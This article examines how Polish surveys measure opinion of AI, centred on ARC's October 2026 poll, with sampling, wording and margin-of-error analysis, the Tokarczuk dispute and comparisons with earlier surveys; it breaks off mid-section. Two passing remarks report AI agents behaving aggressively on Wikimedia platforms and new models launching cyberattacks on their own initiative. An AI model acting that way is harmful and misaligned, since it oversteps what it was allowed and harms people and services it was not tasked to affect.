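# The October 2026 ARC survey of Polish opinion on AI's effects

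## How surveys in Poland measure opinion of AI

In October 2026 the Polish market-research company ARC Rynek i Opinia reported that 36% of Poles see more positive than negative effects from the development of artificial intelligence (AI), while 31% see more negative ones. The figures first appeared in *Młodzi Polacy boją się sztucznej inteligencji, starsi widzą więcej plusów* (2026), an article in the newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Nine days earlier the same newspaper had published a poll by another company, SW Research, in which a clear majority considered AI a threat to humanity. The results can both be right, because the two companies asked different questions, and answers to questions about AI depend a good deal on the wording and on who answers.

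ARC and SW Research are commercial firms. CBOS (Centrum Badania Opinii Społecznej, the Public Opinion Research Centre) is a publicly funded foundation in Warsaw that regularly surveys Poles on social and political matters. Pew Research Center is a non-partisan US institute that asks the same questions in many countries, including Poland. University teams also run surveys. A team at SWPS University produced *To nie mnie zastąpi AI* ("It's not me that AI will replace").

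### Who gets into the sample

All of these organisations question a sample, often of about a thousand people, to estimate what the whole country thinks. The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on how they find those people.

CBOS uses a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. It draws named adults at random from PESEL, the state population register. *Korzystanie ze sztucznej inteligencji* (Litwin and Czarnecka, 2026), a CBOS report on the use of AI, explains that each person drawn receives a letter and chooses between a visit from an interviewer, a telephone call and a web form with a personal login. The questions are the same in all three cases. Researchers call this a mixed-mode survey. In May 2026 CBOS obtained 1,041 interviews this way. Of the respondents, 63.6% chose the visit, 19.4% the telephone call and 17.0% the web form.

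Pollsters without a register of names can sample places first and then people within them. A 2024 face-to-face survey in Poland did this, according to documentation held by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. The survey team divided the regions into urban, semi-urban and rural parts and drew 100 small census areas, with each area's chance of selection proportional to its number of homes. In each selected household, the interviewer listed everyone aged 15 or over, and a computer program picked one at random.

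Pew also uses probability methods abroad and usually aims for at least 1,000 interviews per country, according to Pew Research Center's *International Surveys* (2021). It surveyed Poles both by telephone and face to face in 2024, and by telephone in 2025, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *U.S. Image Declines in Many Nations Amid Low Confidence in Trump*. To measure change between the two years, Pew compared the 2025 answers only with the 2024 telephone answers.

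Commercial firms often use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer web surveys. In quota sampling, they recruit respondents from the panel until the sample matches the population on traits such as sex, age and size of town. This method is quick, and SW Research took only two days, 29 and 30 September 2026, to question 800 adult internet users from its own panel for the poll on AI as a threat. The method note in Rzeczpospolita's *Polacy obawiają się tej technologii. Sondaż nie pozostawia złudzeń* (2026) describes the sample as "random-quota" and adds that the company then weighted the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the totals matched all Poles over 18 on social and demographic traits. Any random selection took place within the panel, so people who had never joined it could not be chosen.

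Leaving out people who are offline may do little harm on many subjects, but it matters more for AI because those people also rarely encounter the technology. Litwin and Czarnecka report that 82% of Polish adults use the internet at least once a week. The share is 97% or higher among those under 45, but it falls to 77% at ages 55 to 64 and to 54% among people aged 65 and over. A web survey can therefore reach nearly all young Poles but only about half of the oldest group. Weighting does not fix this. A company with too few pensioners in its panel can count each one twice, but they are still pensioners who go online, and those pensioners are more likely to use AI. In the CBOS data, 15% of regular internet users aged 65 and over had recently used AI tools, compared with 8% of everyone that age.

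Using an online panel could bias a comparison between young and old Poles. In a 2024 survey, CBOS found that 68% of people who felt fear or anxiety about AI did not use AI tools in daily life, while 59% of enthusiasts did. If the same holds among older Poles, those the panel misses are probably warier of AI than those it reaches, so the panel would make older Poles look somewhat more favourable to AI than they are. Nobody can tell from the panel itself how large this effect is.

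Probability samples have gaps too. Telephone surveys miss people who don't answer calls from unknown numbers, and home visits miss people who are seldom in. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* points out that young people are less likely to respond, so pollsters have to weight up the few who do. Refusals can be very common even in careful surveys. In a March 2026 survey on Pew's randomly recruited American panel, 87% of the invited panel members took part, but the response rate was 3% when counting everyone who had turned down the original invitation or since left the panel, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*. With a random draw, the pollster at least knows whom the survey was meant to reach.

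### Four ways to ask

ARC asks a balance question, which is one that asks whether something has more positive or more negative effects overall. The net balance, the share answering "more positive" minus the share answering "more negative", is a convenient summary, but it hides the respondents who choose neither side because they see both equally or do not know. A net balance of zero could mean that the country is evenly split between the two answers or that almost everyone chose neither.

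Pew's concern question asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the US survey documented in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew swaps the order of the first two answers between respondents and always puts "equally" last. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. The "equally both" share is large partly because Pew offers that answer explicitly. The concern question also measures a feeling, while the balance question asks for a judgement about effects. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still be more concerned than excited, so Pew's "more concerned" share and ARC's "more negative" share are not directly comparable.

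An agree-disagree question gives respondents a single statement and asks whether they accept it. SW Research's yes-or-no question about whether AI is a threat to humanity works the same way, because it presents only that claim and "yes" accepts it.

The fourth form is a list from which people choose their worries, feelings or reasons. In 2024, CBOS gave people who had come across the term "artificial intelligence" a list of feelings and let them choose several. Fear or anxiety was chosen by 59%, curiosity by 58%, distrust by 49% and hope by 27%. Since 59 and 58 add up to 117, at least 17% must have chosen both fear and curiosity. If the question had allowed only one answer, these people would have had to choose one side or the middle.

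Agree-disagree questions are prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to accept whatever statement the pollster gives them. According to research summarised in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, this tendency is greater among less educated and less informed respondents, and when an interviewer is present. Pew recommends offering two opposing statements and letting people choose. In its own experiment with a question about values, switching to this format changed both the overall result and the pattern of differences between more and less educated people. The bias can therefore distort comparisons between groups as well as totals.

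The tendency to agree also affects yes/no questions. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, a peer-reviewed study, covers agree/disagree, true/false and yes/no questions together and finds that this tendency raises the measured level of belief. Milder wording seems to help. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* reports a comparison of the usual agree/disagree scale with one on which people rate how well a statement describes them. The self-description scale produced measurably lower average scores on half of the positively worded items, such as considering oneself a leader, and fewer people gave the same answer repeatedly.

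None of these studies is about Polish views of AI, so they suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. Asking "Is AI a threat?" will probably somewhat inflate the share of people who see a threat, and asking "Is AI a benefit?" would inflate the share who see a benefit. The effect should be smaller in the SW Research poll than in a face-to-face survey, because web respondents have no interviewer to please.

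Surveys that offer a list of answers also understate how common an unlisted worry is. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among voters given five options, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Only 8% of those given the list gave an answer outside it, compared with 43% of those who answered freely.

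Results also depend on whether people tick items on a list or answer each one separately. Pew Research Center (2019) tested this on 4,581 US adults, asking whether they or their close family had been through various misfortunes, such as losing a home to foreclosure. A randomly chosen half ticked what applied on a list, and the other half answered yes or no to every item. Pew concluded that the separate yes/no answers tend to be more accurate, and it now generally avoids tick lists. An empty box may mean "no", but the respondent may also have ticked a couple of items and skipped the rest. If 25% of people tick "privacy" on a list of worries about AI, some of the other 75% may also worry about it.

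The order of the answer options also affects results. In telephone surveys people favour the options they hear last, and on a screen or on paper they favour the ones at the top. Earlier questions also affect answers to later ones. In December 2008, 88% of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country when Pew had just asked them about President Bush, compared with 78% when it had not. A balance question about AI that follows several questions about lost jobs could plausibly get more negative answers than the same question at the start.

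How a survey is conducted can change the answers even when the wording stays the same. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped fieldwork, the Polish team of the European Social Survey, a long-running academic study, replaced home interviews with self-completed questionnaires. *Moving to Survey Self-Completion in Poland* describes how this switch can shape answers on sensitive and cultural topics, where people may give an interviewer the answer that seems respectable. AI is hardly a sensitive topic, but the switch may still affect the middle group. When Pew Research Center moved its US surveys from telephone to web, results shifted more on questions where people interviewed by phone used to volunteer "neither" or "don't know".

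### How much could be chance

Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by a little. The margin of error is the range within which chance alone would move a result in 95 of 100 repeated random samples. For a single share it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share written as a decimal, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier that corresponds to 95 in 100. Take p = 0.36 and n = 1,000. Then 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304; dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0152; and 1.96 times that is 0.030, or about 3 percentage points. (A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages, so 31% and 36% are five points apart.) The true share would then plausibly lie between 33% and 39%.

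Readers of a balance question usually care about the gap between two answers, and the gap has a larger margin. If a sample happens to contain too many optimists, it probably contains too few pessimists, and both errors push the gap the same way. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula for two answers to the same question, here with n in place of his n−1, which makes no practical difference:

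1.96 × √((p1+p2−(p1−p2)²)/n)

Journalists often double the ordinary margin of error to judge a lead. Franklin, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, shows that this overstates the margin when many people choose neither answer. In a 2007 poll of 735 Republican primary voters in North Carolina, Rudy Giuliani led Newt Gingrich by 31% to 25%. Doubling gives a margin of 7.2 points, which suggests the six-point lead could be noise, but the correct margin is 5.4 points, smaller than the lead. Doubling also overstates the margin for any balance question with a large middle group.

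Comparing young with old requires a third calculation, because the two shares come from different people. Franklin gives it for two separate polls, and it works equally well for two age groups in one random sample:

1.96 × √(p1(1−p1)/n1 + p2(1−p2)/n2)

The main problem is that the age groups are small. The CBOS sample of May 2026 contained 85 people aged 18 to 24 and 264 aged 65 or over. On a question that divides people about evenly, the margin of error is roughly 11 points for the young group and 6 for the old one, and the two groups would have to differ by about 12 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

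Weighting and the clustering of interviews in a few places widen the margin of error. ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008) cites US exit polls in which 1,000 interviews have a margin of 4.5 points instead of 3. A lead within the margin may still be real. In ABC's example, a candidate leads by 51% to 45% among 772 voters, which is within sampling error, but the probability that this candidate is ahead is 91%.

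All three formulas hold only for random samples. ABC News notes that no margin of sampling error can be calculated for volunteers from an internet panel. For a quota sample from an online panel, the formulas are only a guide, because they give the error that a random sample of the same size would have had. A gap smaller than that is too small to rely on. A larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still reflect the kind of people who join panels.

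## The ARC survey of October 2026

ARC showed the results of its AI survey to Rzeczpospolita first, and the newspaper published them on 13 October 2026 in an article by the journalist Piotr Mazurkiewicz. ARC does not appear to have put out a release of its own, so this article is the main record of the survey. Mazurkiewicz reports eight percentages from it:

| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
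| Balance of effects | More positive | 36% |
| | More negative | 31% |
| Main benefits | Makes various areas of life easier | 39% |
| | Speeds up many processes | 30% |
| | Takes over tasks from people | nearly a quarter |
| Main worries | Lost jobs | 27% |
| | Manipulation | 24% |
| | Fading creativity | 22% |

He also reports, without giving figures, that people up to 35 see more negatives in AI, while people aged 36 to 65 see more positives.

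The net balance is plus 5 points. The two answers add up to 67%, which leaves 33% in the middle group. Mazurkiewicz writes that Poles are strongly divided, with almost equally large groups seeing more advantages and more drawbacks. This fairly describes the two thirds who took a side, since they split 54 to 46, but it leaves out the other third. If most of the middle group weighed the good and the bad and found that they cancel out, many Poles are ambivalent. If most of them had no opinion, the net balance could move quickly once they form one.

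ARC's political polling shows how much a group like this can matter. Rzeczpospolita's *KO prowadzi w sondażu, ale uwagę zwraca co innego. Zaskakujący wynik* (2026) reports an ARC party poll in which the leading party had 26% and about a quarter of respondents did not know whom they would vote for, which the newspaper treated as the most striking result.

### How ARC probably ran the survey

Mazurkiewicz presents the results without the sample size, interview dates, method or question wording, each of which affects how far a reader can trust the figures.

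He paraphrases the balance question in at least two ways, first as positive effects and negative phenomena, and a little later as advantages and drawbacks. People might answer these differently. A student who finds a chatbot useful might see many advantages in it and still think that AI is having a bad effect on the country. It is also unclear whether ARC asked about effects so far or future effects, and whether it offered "both equally" as an answer. If it didn't, some people who would have chosen that answer probably picked a side.

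The interview dates matter because AI was in the news, and people could well answer more negatively in a week of bad stories about it than in a quiet month. The article links to a report that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had behaved aggressively on the platforms of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The same newspaper did print the dates of the party poll, which ran from 28 July to 2 August.

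ARC's older surveys give some idea of its usual method. krakow.pl's *Plany wyjazdowe Polaków*, a notice about a survey of travel plans, reports that 1,030 people aged 18 to 65 filled in ARC's web questionnaire between 22 and 26 April 2020, and describes them as a representative sample of adult Poles. In December 2016, ARC Rynek i Opinia asked 500 people on the web panel epanel.pl about a list of consumer trends and described the sample as representative in age, sex, education and place of residence. If ARC used the same method in 2026, the AI survey also used an online panel and had roughly 500 to 1,000 respondents.

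The older group in the AI survey stops at 65, which was also the age limit of the 2020 survey, so ARC probably did not question anyone above that age. "Poles" would then mean Poles aged 18 to 65, and the "older" people in the newspaper's headline would be mostly of working age, some as young as 36.

The people ARC left out made up roughly a quarter of CBOS's May 2026 sample. If they are also a quarter of all adults, they would need a net balance of minus 15 to cancel the five-point lead among the other three quarters, for instance with 25% seeing AI's effects as more positive and 40% as more negative. A lean that strong is not implausible in the age group with the least experience of AI. It is just as possible that most of them would say they do not know, which would shrink the lead without reversing it.

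### Whether the five-point lead could be chance

If ARC questioned 1,000 people, the margin of error on the 5-point lead is about 5.1 points, so the lead may be due to chance. Franklin's formula for comparing two answers to the same question adds the shares (0.36 + 0.31 = 0.67) and subtracts the square of their difference (0.05² = 0.0025), which gives 0.6675. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0258, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.051.

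Without the sample size, it is unclear whether the 5-point lead exceeds its margin of error. With 1,030 respondents, as in 2020, the margin would be 4.99 points, and the lead would just exceed it. With 500, as in 2016, the margin would be 7.2 points. The exact lead could also be anywhere between 4 and 6 points if ARC rounded both shares to whole numbers.

Still, if a truly random sample of 1,000 showed a five-point lead, the probability that the optimists really are ahead would be about 97% for a reader who started with no view either way. With 500 respondents, it would be about 91%. The size of the lead is uncertain, because with 1,000 respondents the data would fit anything from no lead to a lead of about ten points.

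All this assumes random sampling, which ARC probably did not use. A panel slightly more favourable to AI than the population would be enough to produce the lead. If the panel overstated the positive answer by two and a half points and understated the negative one by the same amount, the true net balance would be zero. The safest reading is that optimists and pessimists were about equally common among Poles aged 18 to 65, perhaps with slightly more optimists.

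### How far the young and the older could differ

The results by age drew the headline, and they are the part with the least published detail. The overall figures do limit what the age groups can have answered, though. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 respondents were 35 or younger and 700 were older. The overall net balance is then the average of the two groups' net balances, weighted by size:

0.3 × (net balance up to 35) + 0.7 × (net balance from 36 to 65) = 5

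More people in the younger group see negatives than positives, so the group's net balance is below zero. For the average to be plus 5, the older group's net balance must be above plus 7.

Sampling error is larger in groups of this size. Among 300 people, the margin of error on the net balance, the gap between positive and negative answers, is about 9 points (1.96 × √(0.6675/300) = 0.092). Among 700 people it is about 6 points. The difference between the two net balances is subject to both errors, so its margin is about 11 points (the square root of 9.2² + 6.1²).

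The table shows what three possible results for the young would imply.

| Net balance up to 35 (assumed) | Net balance 36 to 65 (implied) | Difference | Clearly less favourable than the older group? | Clearly negative on balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +8 | 9 | No | No |
| −5 | +9 | 14 | Yes | No |
| −10 | +11 | 21 | Yes | Yes |

A moderate result like the one in the middle row would be good evidence that the young are less favourable to AI than people aged 36 to 65, but not that they are negative on balance, which is how Rzeczpospolita presents them. Good evidence of that would require a net balance of around minus 9 or lower. ARC must have the figure, and publishing it would show which row is closest.

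An online panel may also exaggerate the difference, because the people it misses are mostly older and probably warier of AI. The effect is probably modest. If the panel couldn't reach a tenth of people aged 36 to 65, and their net balance were 30 points lower than the rest of the group's, the panel would overstate the group's net balance by 3 points. That could explain a good part of a 9-point difference, but not much of a 21-point one.

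The headline also goes further than the reported results by saying that young Poles are afraid of AI, and the opening summary says the article will explain why they fear it most. But the balance question does not measure fear. A 25-year-old could answer "more negative" because they think AI fills the internet with rubbish and makes students lazy, without being afraid of it. Mazurkiewicz does report a fear of job losses, but only for the whole sample, not by age.

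He calls the age pattern surprising, presumably because people expect the young to like new technology. Other surveys of Poles conflict on age, but *Sztuczna inteligencja budzi strach nad Wisłą. Polacy obawiają się nie tylko zwolnień* (2026), Rzeczpospolita's report on Pew's Polish results, also mentions fear among the young.

### The benefits and worries people named

Mazurkiewicz writes that Poles "still" see making life easier as one of AI's greatest advantages, which suggests a comparison with an earlier survey, perhaps the one ARC ran in 2024. He does not say whether respondents chose from a list or answered in their own words, or how many answers they could give, so the 73% who did not name job losses may include many who also worry about them.

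All three benefits are practical ones, in that life gets easier, things go faster, and a machine does part of the work, while the worries are mostly about society. Someone who saves an hour a day with a chatbot can also think, without contradiction, that AI will put other people out of work and make politics more dishonest. To give an overall verdict, such people have to weigh how AI helps them against the harm they expect it to do to society, which may be one reason the middle group is so large.

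Nearly a quarter of respondents like AI because it takes over tasks from people, and 27% fear that it will eliminate jobs. Both answers describe the same development, and whether it is good depends largely on whether someone was earning a living from the task.

Respondents named lost jobs most often, three points ahead of manipulation and five ahead of fading creativity. With 1,000 respondents, the lead over manipulation has a margin of error of up to 4.4 points. The margin is smaller if many people named both worries, because the two shares then tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. It would drop below 3 points only if more than half of those who named lost jobs also named manipulation. The lead over creativity exceeds its margin of at most 4.3 points. Lost jobs therefore probably worry more Poles than fading creativity does, but manipulation may worry just as many.

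### The dispute over Olga Tokarczuk

The worry about creativity does not surprise Mazurkiewicz, who connects it with a dispute over Olga Tokarczuk, the Polish novelist who won the 2018 Nobel Prize in Literature. In May 2026 Tokarczuk spoke at Impact'26, a large conference in Poznań. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish Nobel literature laureate Tokarczuk sparks controversy after admitting using AI* (2026), she said she had bought the most advanced version of a language model and was often shocked by how much it broadened her creative thinking. She would give it an idea and ask, "Darling, how could we develop this beautifully?"

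She had asked the model which songs the characters in her new novel might have danced to several decades ago. One of its suggestions contained an obvious mistake, and she warned the audience about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. She also said that she grieved for traditional literature, written over months by one person working alone, and did not believe that any chatbot would ever write as exquisitely.

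Tokarczuk's enthusiasm got more attention than her grief. Szczepan Twardoch, another well-known novelist who spoke at the conference, wrote on Facebook that he would have to lose his mind to use a language model for literature. He did not name Tokarczuk. The writer Ziemowit Szczerek defended her, complained of "moral outrage" and saw no reason she should not have some fun with AI. The dispute also spread abroad. *Why Olga Tokarczuk Is Wrong About AI* (Charman, 2026), published in the magazine ArtReview, said that her remarks had rightly hit a nerve. They drew wide attention on the same day as claims that AI had produced most of a prize-winning short story. The story's writer reportedly denied those claims.

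Tokarczuk answered on 19 May with a statement, printed in English in Lit Hub's *Olga Tokarczuk has responded to the controversy* (2026). She said that she had written the novel alone and used AI only to document and check facts faster, verifying what it told her. She added that dreams sometimes inspire her, and that they are her own. The statement describes a narrower use of AI than her talk did. Asking which songs people danced to is research, but asking a model to develop an idea is closer to writing, and she explains that remark only by saying that listeners can misunderstand someone speaking to a live audience. LB.ua's *Ольга Токарчук* (2026) reports that during a visit to Kyiv she again described AI as a reference tool and talked about the fear of losing critical thinking.

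Rzeczpospolita had its own reason to remember all this in October, because Tokarczuk's publisher, Wydawnictwo Literackie, had refused to pass on written questions from one of its journalists, Adam Pantak. Three of the questions were about her use of AI. PCh24.pl, a Catholic news site openly hostile to Tokarczuk, retold Pantak's account the day before the ARC article, in *„Rzeczpospolitej” odmówiono wywiadu z Olgą Tokarczuk. Pytania były niedość wygodne* (2026). By his account, a representative of the publisher objected by phone to the questions' confrontational tone, but the formal reason was that they went beyond the agreed topics.

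Mazurkiewicz suggested the link between the dispute and ARC's 22%, but none of the results he reports concerns Tokarczuk, and the dispute was about five months old when they appeared. To show that it made Poles more worried about creativity, ARC would need answers to the same question from shortly before May. The two subjects also differ somewhat, since Twardoch objected to a writer using a language model for literature at all, while the survey answer is about creativity fading, which could just as well mean schoolchildren no longer writing their own essays. The dispute may have given some respondents an example to think of, but most of the 22% could have had this worry without it.

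### Czarnecki's interpretation

Explaining the results in the article, Adam Czarnecki, vice-president of ARC, says Poles see AI's practical benefits because they use it more and more, though they are sometimes uncritical of the information it gives them. He attributes serious concern to continuing media reports of dangers, including cyberattacks that the newest models carry out on their own initiative, but thinks the main concern is the threat to jobs.

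According to the next part of the explanation, the threat is most visible to young people entering the labour market, who may already feel it in their careers because AI is replacing people who do mental work. This part appears without quotation marks between two quotations from Czarnecki and is probably Mazurkiewicz's paraphrase of him.

Little of this comes from the survey results. ARC measured how many people named each benefit and each worry, and how two age groups answered the balance question. Czarnecki's claim that jobs are the main concern has some support, since job loss was the most frequently named worry, but its narrow lead over manipulation makes the claim less certain than he suggests. The number of people who name a worry also does not show how much it matters to them. To find that out, ARC would have to ask which single worry matters most, or check which worries are associated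 with a "more negative" answer.

Czarnecki's explanation of the age pattern is plausible, and it could be tested by comparing the worries of younger and older respondents. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 respondents were 35 or younger. If 40% of them named lost jobs, the share in the older group would have to be about 21% to give the overall 27%. A difference that large, with the other worries about equal in both groups, would strongly support his explanation. If the young stood out on manipulation or creativity instead, it would look wrong. They might, because young people spend a lot of time on social media, where they may come across faked pictures and videos more often, and many are still in education, where AI changes how they learn to write and think. ARC has the data for this comparison, and Czarnecki may have seen the result, but Mazurkiewicz doesn't report worries by age.

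In a separate survey for the job site OLX Praca, covered in Rzeczpospolita's *Tego Zetki naprawdę boją się na rynku pracy. Badanie może zaskakiwać* (2026), only 5% of Poles aged 18 to 29 said AI caused them no anxiety about their professional future. This does not show that their fears are well founded or that older workers worry less.

If using AI shows people its benefits, as Czarnecki's explanation implies, the heaviest users should be the most positive. Yet the group that sees more negatives is the one Mazurkiewicz calls the most open to new technology. He cites another study, in which two thirds of respondents aged 18 to 35 had used AI while shopping, although only one in ten did so regularly. Both of Czarnecki's claims can be true if worry about work outweighs convenience among the young. Frequent use may also make people more critical, because they see more of the mistakes. To tell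 these explanations apart, ARC would have to compare users and non-users of the same age.

Czarnecki ends his interpretation with a forecast. He finds it hard to say for certain, but he thinks the controversy will not hold AI back. In his view, companies gain so clearly from AI, mainly through lower costs, that only restrictive laws could stop or delay its adoption. Consumers' fears, he says, "unfortunately" will not stop it either. A survey about AI's effects cannot test a prediction about what companies will do, so the forecast rests on his knowledge of business. He is probably right that customers' fear has a limited effect, since much of the saving comes from work they never see, such as accounting or programming. Their reluctance could matter more where they deal with AI directly. If few shoppers use an AI assistant regularly, shops have less reason to pay for one, which could slow adoption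 even without restrictive laws.

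## The ARC survey of 2024 and what changed in two years

In an earlier ARC survey of Poles, reported in November 2024, 30% of respondents said that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, 28% said the opposite and 42% were undecided, a net balance of plus 2 points. The figures appear in WBJ's *42% of Poles use AI in their private lives, 19% at work* (2024), a short item in the Warsaw Business Journal, which credits the Polish news site inwestycje.pl.

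Three quarters of Poles aged 18 to 65 had come across the idea of AI, but only 15% rated their knowledge of it as good or very good. In all, 44% used AI, 42% in private life and 19% at work, so about 17% used it in both and about 2% only at work.

### The international study behind the figures

The Polish numbers almost certainly come from a survey of 21 countries by IRIS (International Research Institutes), a network of independent research firms. The network questioned 14,096 people between June and August 2024, including 1,055 in Poland. Its Greek member, Focus Bari, presents the results in *Παγκόσμιες Τάσεις & Αντιλήψεις για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Global trends and perceptions of artificial intelligence"). The presentation does not mention ARC, but 75% of its Polish respondents had heard of AI and 30% saw more advantages than disadvantages, the same figures as in the ARC survey. The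 share who saw more advantages was similar in Finland (30%) and France (28%), the two countries whose views WBJ likens to Poland's.

WBJ compares two different measures when it writes that Poland, with 15% rating their knowledge of AI as good, trails Switzerland with 98% and Spain with 93%. In the Focus Bari presentation, the Swiss and Spanish figures are the shares who had *heard* of AI, for which the Polish figure is 75%. A separate Swiss survey, mediachange.ch's *“Artificial Intelligence” in Switzerland 2024* (2024), likewise found that 98% of Swiss internet users had heard of AI tools.

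IRIS found that 36% of people in Switzerland, 21% in Poland and 12% in Spain felt informed about AI, which puts Poland ahead of Spain. The 21% probably covers only the 75% of Poles who had heard of AI, because 21% of 75% is close to ARC's 15%. Private use fits the same pattern, as 56% of 75% is 42%. The newspaper's figure of 43% for private use of AI in Switzerland looks like another slip, because IRIS gives 57% for private use and 43% for use at work.

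### Comparing 2024 with 2026

By October 2026 the share answering positively had risen to 36% and the share answering negatively to 31%. The table assumes 1,000 randomly chosen respondents in each wave. Franklin's formula for separate polls gives the margins for the first three rows. For the middle group, the margin is 1.96 × √((0.42 × 0.58 + 0.33 × 0.67)/1,000) = 0.042, or 4.2 points. The margin for the net balance combines the sampling errors of both waves and is 1.96 × √((0.5796 + 0.6675)/1,000) = 0.069, or 6.9 points.

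| | 2024 | 2026 | Change (points) | Margin of error | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More positive | 30% | 36% | +6 | 4.1 | Yes |
| More negative | 28% | 31% | +3 | 4.0 | No |
| Middle group | 42% | 33% | −9 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Net balance | +2 | +5 | +3 | 6.9 | No |

More Poles took a side in 2026, but the balance between the sides did not clearly move. Among those who chose one, the split went from 52–48 to 54–46 in favour of the positive answer. The data are consistent with anything from a 4-point fall in the net balance to a 10-point rise. A small rise is still more likely than a fall, and for a reader with no prior view, the probability of any rise is about 80%. The rise in positive answers would exceed its margin of error even if the 2026 sample had been only 500 people, since with 1,055 respondents in 2024 that margin would be 5.0 points.

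The comparison with 2024 assumes that ARC asked the same question both times, but it may not have. The IRIS question was about the advantages and disadvantages of developments in AI "for humanity", with answers on a five-point scale. Focus Bari counts 4 and 5 as positive, 1 and 2 as negative, and 3 as neither, so most of ARC's 42% "undecided" probably chose the middle of the scale. For 2026, only Rzeczpospolita's paraphrase of the question is available. If ARC replaced the scale with a direct choice between two sides, the middle group could have shrunk and positive answers could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

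The 2024 results also depend on whom ARC asked. The shares for knowledge and use differ between the Polish and Greek reports because one counts everybody and the other only people who had heard of AI, but the 30% is the same in both. Either IRIS asked everyone the balance question, or both reports give the result for the three quarters who had heard of AI. If IRIS asked everyone, the 42% probably includes many people who had never heard of AI and picked the middle for lack of a better answer. That group would have shrunk simply because AI became better known.

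### The same year, a different balance

CBOS asked a similar question in the same summer and got a much gloomier answer. *Sztuczna inteligencja w opiniach Polaków* (2024) is based on interviews with a probability sample of 1,055 adults (by coincidence the same number as IRIS) between 10 and 20 June 2024. CBOS asked the 76% who knew the term "artificial intelligence" whether further development of the technology would cause more threats or more benefits. Of these, 38% said more threats, 24% said more benefits, and 29% said both, while 9% found it hard to say. The net balance of minus 14 is 16 points below ARC's, and the margin of error on that difference is only about 7 points.

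ARC left out people over 65, but this cannot account for the gap. If they made up a quarter of the CBOS sample, as they did in 2026, they were about 19% of the respondents who knew the term, because only 56% of people that age knew it. For all younger respondents to have matched ARC's net balance of plus 2, the oldest group would have needed a net balance of about minus 84.

Wording is a more likely cause. A threat is something to fear, while a drawback can be minor, and CBOS asked about the future. The Polish online panel Ariadna allows a partial check because it combines a panel sample with the word "threats". *Konsument w obliczu AI* (Baran, 2025) gives Ariadna's question, which made respondents choose whether AI brings, or will bring, people more benefits or more threats. In 2024, 45% of its 2,080 respondents chose benefits and 55% threats. Without the middle group, the CBOS split was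 39–61 and ARC's was 52–48, so Ariadna's was about halfway between them. That would fit with wording and sampling each explaining part of the gap. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how the CBOS middle group would have split if forced to choose.

| Survey | Fieldwork | People asked | More positive / benefits | Middle group | More negative / threats | Net balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
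| CBOS | 10–20 June 2024 | about 800 | 24% | 38% | 38% | −14 |
| ARC | June–August 2024 (probable) | 1,055 (probable) | 30% | 42% | 28% | +2 |
| Ariadna | 2024 | 2,080 | 45% | not offered | 55% | −10 |
| Ariadna | 8–13 May 2025 | 1,113 | 49% | not offered | 51% | −2 |

Ariadna's 2025 survey used quotas for sex, age and size of town. Many respondents did not hold their view strongly. Only 12% said "definitely more threats" and 8% "definitely more benefits". The other 80% chose one of the two answers that began with "rather", and many of them would probably have chosen a middle option if Baran had offered one.

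### Did opinion improve?

In the Ariadna surveys, the share seeing more benefits rose by 4 points in a year, just above the 3.6-point margin of error that random samples of that size would have. The research firm Zymetria found a clearer shift when it asked about people's general attitude to AI. According to Zymetria's *Sztuczna inteligencja w oczach Polaków* (2025), a press release on its AI Barometr 2025 study, negative attitudes fell from 19% in December 2024 to 12% in August 2025, while positive ones rose from just over 40% to nearly 50%. More than a third were neutral. Questions about attitudes tend to get more positive answers than questions about threats. The release omits the exact wording and the sample size, but a fall from 19% to 12% would be statistically significant with about 200 randomly chosen people in each wave.

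Zymetria reports that fear of the technology itself has fallen while unease about how people might use it has grown. The published figures support the first claim better than the second. Manipulated information was the most common worry, but the share went from 43% to 42%. Fear of hacking and data abuse, which is also a fear of misuse, dropped from 38% to 29%. Worry about growing dependence on technology rose from 36% to 39%, though the survey would need about 2,000 people per wave to distinguish a change that small from chance. The figures support the weaker claim that misuse remained the leading concern while some other fears receded.

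Barbara Krug, Zymetria's president, also says that Poles are not afraid that AI could replace them at work. The release gives no figure for this. It presents the worries as barriers to using AI, and people asked what puts them off a chatbot may well not mention unemployment, even if they expect it. In the CBOS survey, where people described the threats in their own words, problems in the labour market and growing inequality came first with 27%, ahead of surveillance and crime (15%), manipulation (13%) and loss of control over AI (12%). Only 5% mentioned people becoming duller, lazier or less creative, compared with the 22% who named fading creativity in ARC's 2026 survey. If ARC gave people a list to choose from, the difference in method could explain most of that gap.

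Both improvements date from before the autumn of 2025. Pew's measure has since worsened, with the share of Poles mainly concerned about AI rising from 37% to 45% in a year, as Rzeczpospolita reported in September 2026. Opinion may therefore have warmed until 2025 and then cooled, in which case ARC's two waves, more than two years apart, would show only the net change.

### Users, the young and their jobs in 2024

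People who used AI were far more favourable to it in 2024. CBOS reports that 58% of those who expected more benefits used AI in daily life, compared with 25% of those who expected more threats. Its text treats the 58% as the share of users who see benefits, but the percentages in its table run the other way. Combining them with the overall results gives the shares among users and non-users:

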